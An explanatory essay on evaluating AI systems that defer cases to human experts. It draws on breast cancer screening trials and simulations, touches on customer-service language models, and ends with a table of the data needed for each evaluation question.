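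Eisemann and colleagues tested for leftover bias by repeating the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. They found a difference of 0.8 percent and concluded that no confounding remained. This conclusion is too strong because the interval runs from −9.9 to 11.6 percent, which allows for a bias more than half the size of the estimated benefit. MASAI's randomised result makes it more credible that the AI helped PRAIM's radiologists find more cancers, but it can't confirm how many more because the two pipelines used the AI differently.

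### Replaying stored readings

PRAIM's software was developed from a simulation described in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig and colleagues, 2022). The researchers ran a model on old mammograms with known outcomes, using the model's answer where it was confident and the radiologist's stored decision elsewhere. AuntMinnie's news report on the study, *Radiologists and AI*, gives the results.

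| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model and radiologist combined | 89.8% | 94.4% |

Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) also replayed stored readings to evaluate a learned rule for choosing between a model and a clinician. These simulations cost little and put no patient at risk. Researchers can try hundreds of thresholds on the same images, so replay is a good way to discard poor rules before a trial.

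But these readings, like other stored labels, can't show how people would respond to the new system. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted fewer than half of the alerts they saw (1,077 of 2,233), and nobody had foreseen that they would switch software according to the tag. Stored data may also not match the simulated pipeline. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) notes that one German simulation used only the first radiologist's decision, although the programme normally has two.

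Thresholds chosen on old images can also fail on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored examinations and then ran it at 12 British sites without letting it influence care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the threshold had to be recalibrated.

Archives also lack some of the outcomes needed to judge the model. If it would have recalled a woman whom both radiologists cleared, the archive usually can't show whether she had a detectable cancer at the time. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution used in Aberdeen, which combined simulation with live use. The AI ran in the background for 10,889 women while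 radiologists and other trained readers worked as usual. When only the AI flagged a woman for recall, human readers looked at her images again. They reviewed 1,345 examinations this way, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers.

With these extra outcomes, de Vries and colleagues could compare 17 ways of using the AI, whereas a randomised trial can usually test only one or two. Their main option, which combined the live second look with simulated triage, detected 10.4 percent more cancers and reduced readings by up to 31 percent. They acknowledge that the simulated part assumes changes in workload don't affect readers' performance. The study also left out the tenth of examinations that the AI couldn't accept, so the gains would be smaller across all women.

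Eisemann and colleagues used PRAIM's data to simulate something closer to full deferral, in which nobody reads the examinations the model tagged as normal. Detection was still 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15 percent lower. Across both groups, radiologists had found 45 cancers among the tagged examinations and recalled 3,022 women who did not have cancer, or 67 false alarms for every cancer. However, removing these examinations would raise the share of women with a detected cancer from about 6 to 14 per 1,000 among those left for radiologists, and a different mix of cases can change how people read them.

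*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that tested this kind of partial automation with new readings. The mammograms of 31,301 women went through standard double reading and, in parallel, an AI strategy in which software cleared the low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent and raised detection by 15.2 percent, but it also raised recalls by 14.8 percent, a larger increase than the trial's limit allowed.

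Each woman served as her own comparison, so the interval around the detection result, 6.6 to 24.4 percent, was much narrower than MASAI's, even though the trial had less than a third as many women. But because every woman also received standard reading, the trial can't show how many interval cancers would follow if the software's clearance were final.

### Separating the parts of a bundle

In MASAI's AI arm, most examinations no longer had a second reader, and radiologists saw risk scores and marks and were told to recall the women at highest risk. The 76 additional cancers are the net result of all these changes. For example, the scores and marks might have led to 100 more detections and the loss of second readers to 24 fewer. A clinic that wanted to reduce readings without paying for the marks couldn't tell from the totals whether it would find more cancers or fewer.

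The same problem makes it hard to combine trials. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) pools MASAI with two other prospective studies, one in which AI replaced a radiologist and one in which it supported single reading. The pooled detection ratio is 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55), but the review advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

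A trial with four arms could separate the effects of triage and marks by offering both, triage only, marks only, or neither. Measuring how the two features interact would take about four times as many women as measuring the effect of one feature on its own with the same precision.

Some of this information may be available without new patients. Hernström and colleagues did not run the AI on the control group's images. Running the same version on them now would let researchers compare the arms at each risk score. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 in either arm, so a difference there would come from the AI's information and the instruction to recall. For scores from 1 to 7, where the software showed no marks, the comparison would be between one radiologist who knew the score and two who did not.

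Logging the model's answers in a trial of full deferral would also let evaluators estimate the effect of deferring on the deferred cases. Systems A and B, for example, would both show a gain of 4 points in a trial against the radiologist alone, and evaluators could tell only from the log that deferring helps in A and does harm in B.

The log must record decisions, but MASAI's software produced only risk scores, so the evaluator should set in advance what score counts as a decision to recall a woman. If some true findings remain unknown, the hospital needs extra reviews like those in Aberdeen. Without them, it can only put bounds on the effect.

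### Language models that hand over to staff

Logging is less useful when a language model answers customers and passes some to staff, because what a customer writes next depends on the reply. The company has to randomise the handover, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to transfer the customer or let the model continue.

Sawarni and colleagues randomised a similar choice, but in a simulated shop with an AI reviewer, so their results can't show how real customers and staff would respond. A field trial would have to allow for queues, perhaps by randomising the deferral rule by day. It should measure whether the customer's problem was solved, for example by checking whether they had to get in touch again within a week. The end of a conversation is a poor measure, since customers also leave when they give up.

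### The least data for each question

A full trial is expensive, and many questions about a deferring system can be answered without one. The first four rows assume that the true outcomes of the cases are known and that the experts work as they do now.

| Question | Least data that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which of two pipelines is more accurate? | The final answers of both on the same cases |
| Does deferring help on the deferred cases? | The model's and the expert's answers on a random sample of them |
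| Would the expert alone do better than the system? | The system's results, plus expert readings of a random sample of kept cases |
| Should the system defer slightly more or less? | Both parties' answers near the threshold, or many results on either side of it |
| Does a new pipeline reduce errors when outcomes appear after only one of the decisions? | Random assignment to the old or new pipeline, with all decisions and the outcomes that appear |
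| Does a new message or workload change the expert's accuracy? | Random assignment of sessions, experts or sites to each version |
| Which part of a pipeline produces the benefit? | A trial that varies the parts separately |
| Are people better off in the long run? | A randomised trial that follows them until the outcome appears |
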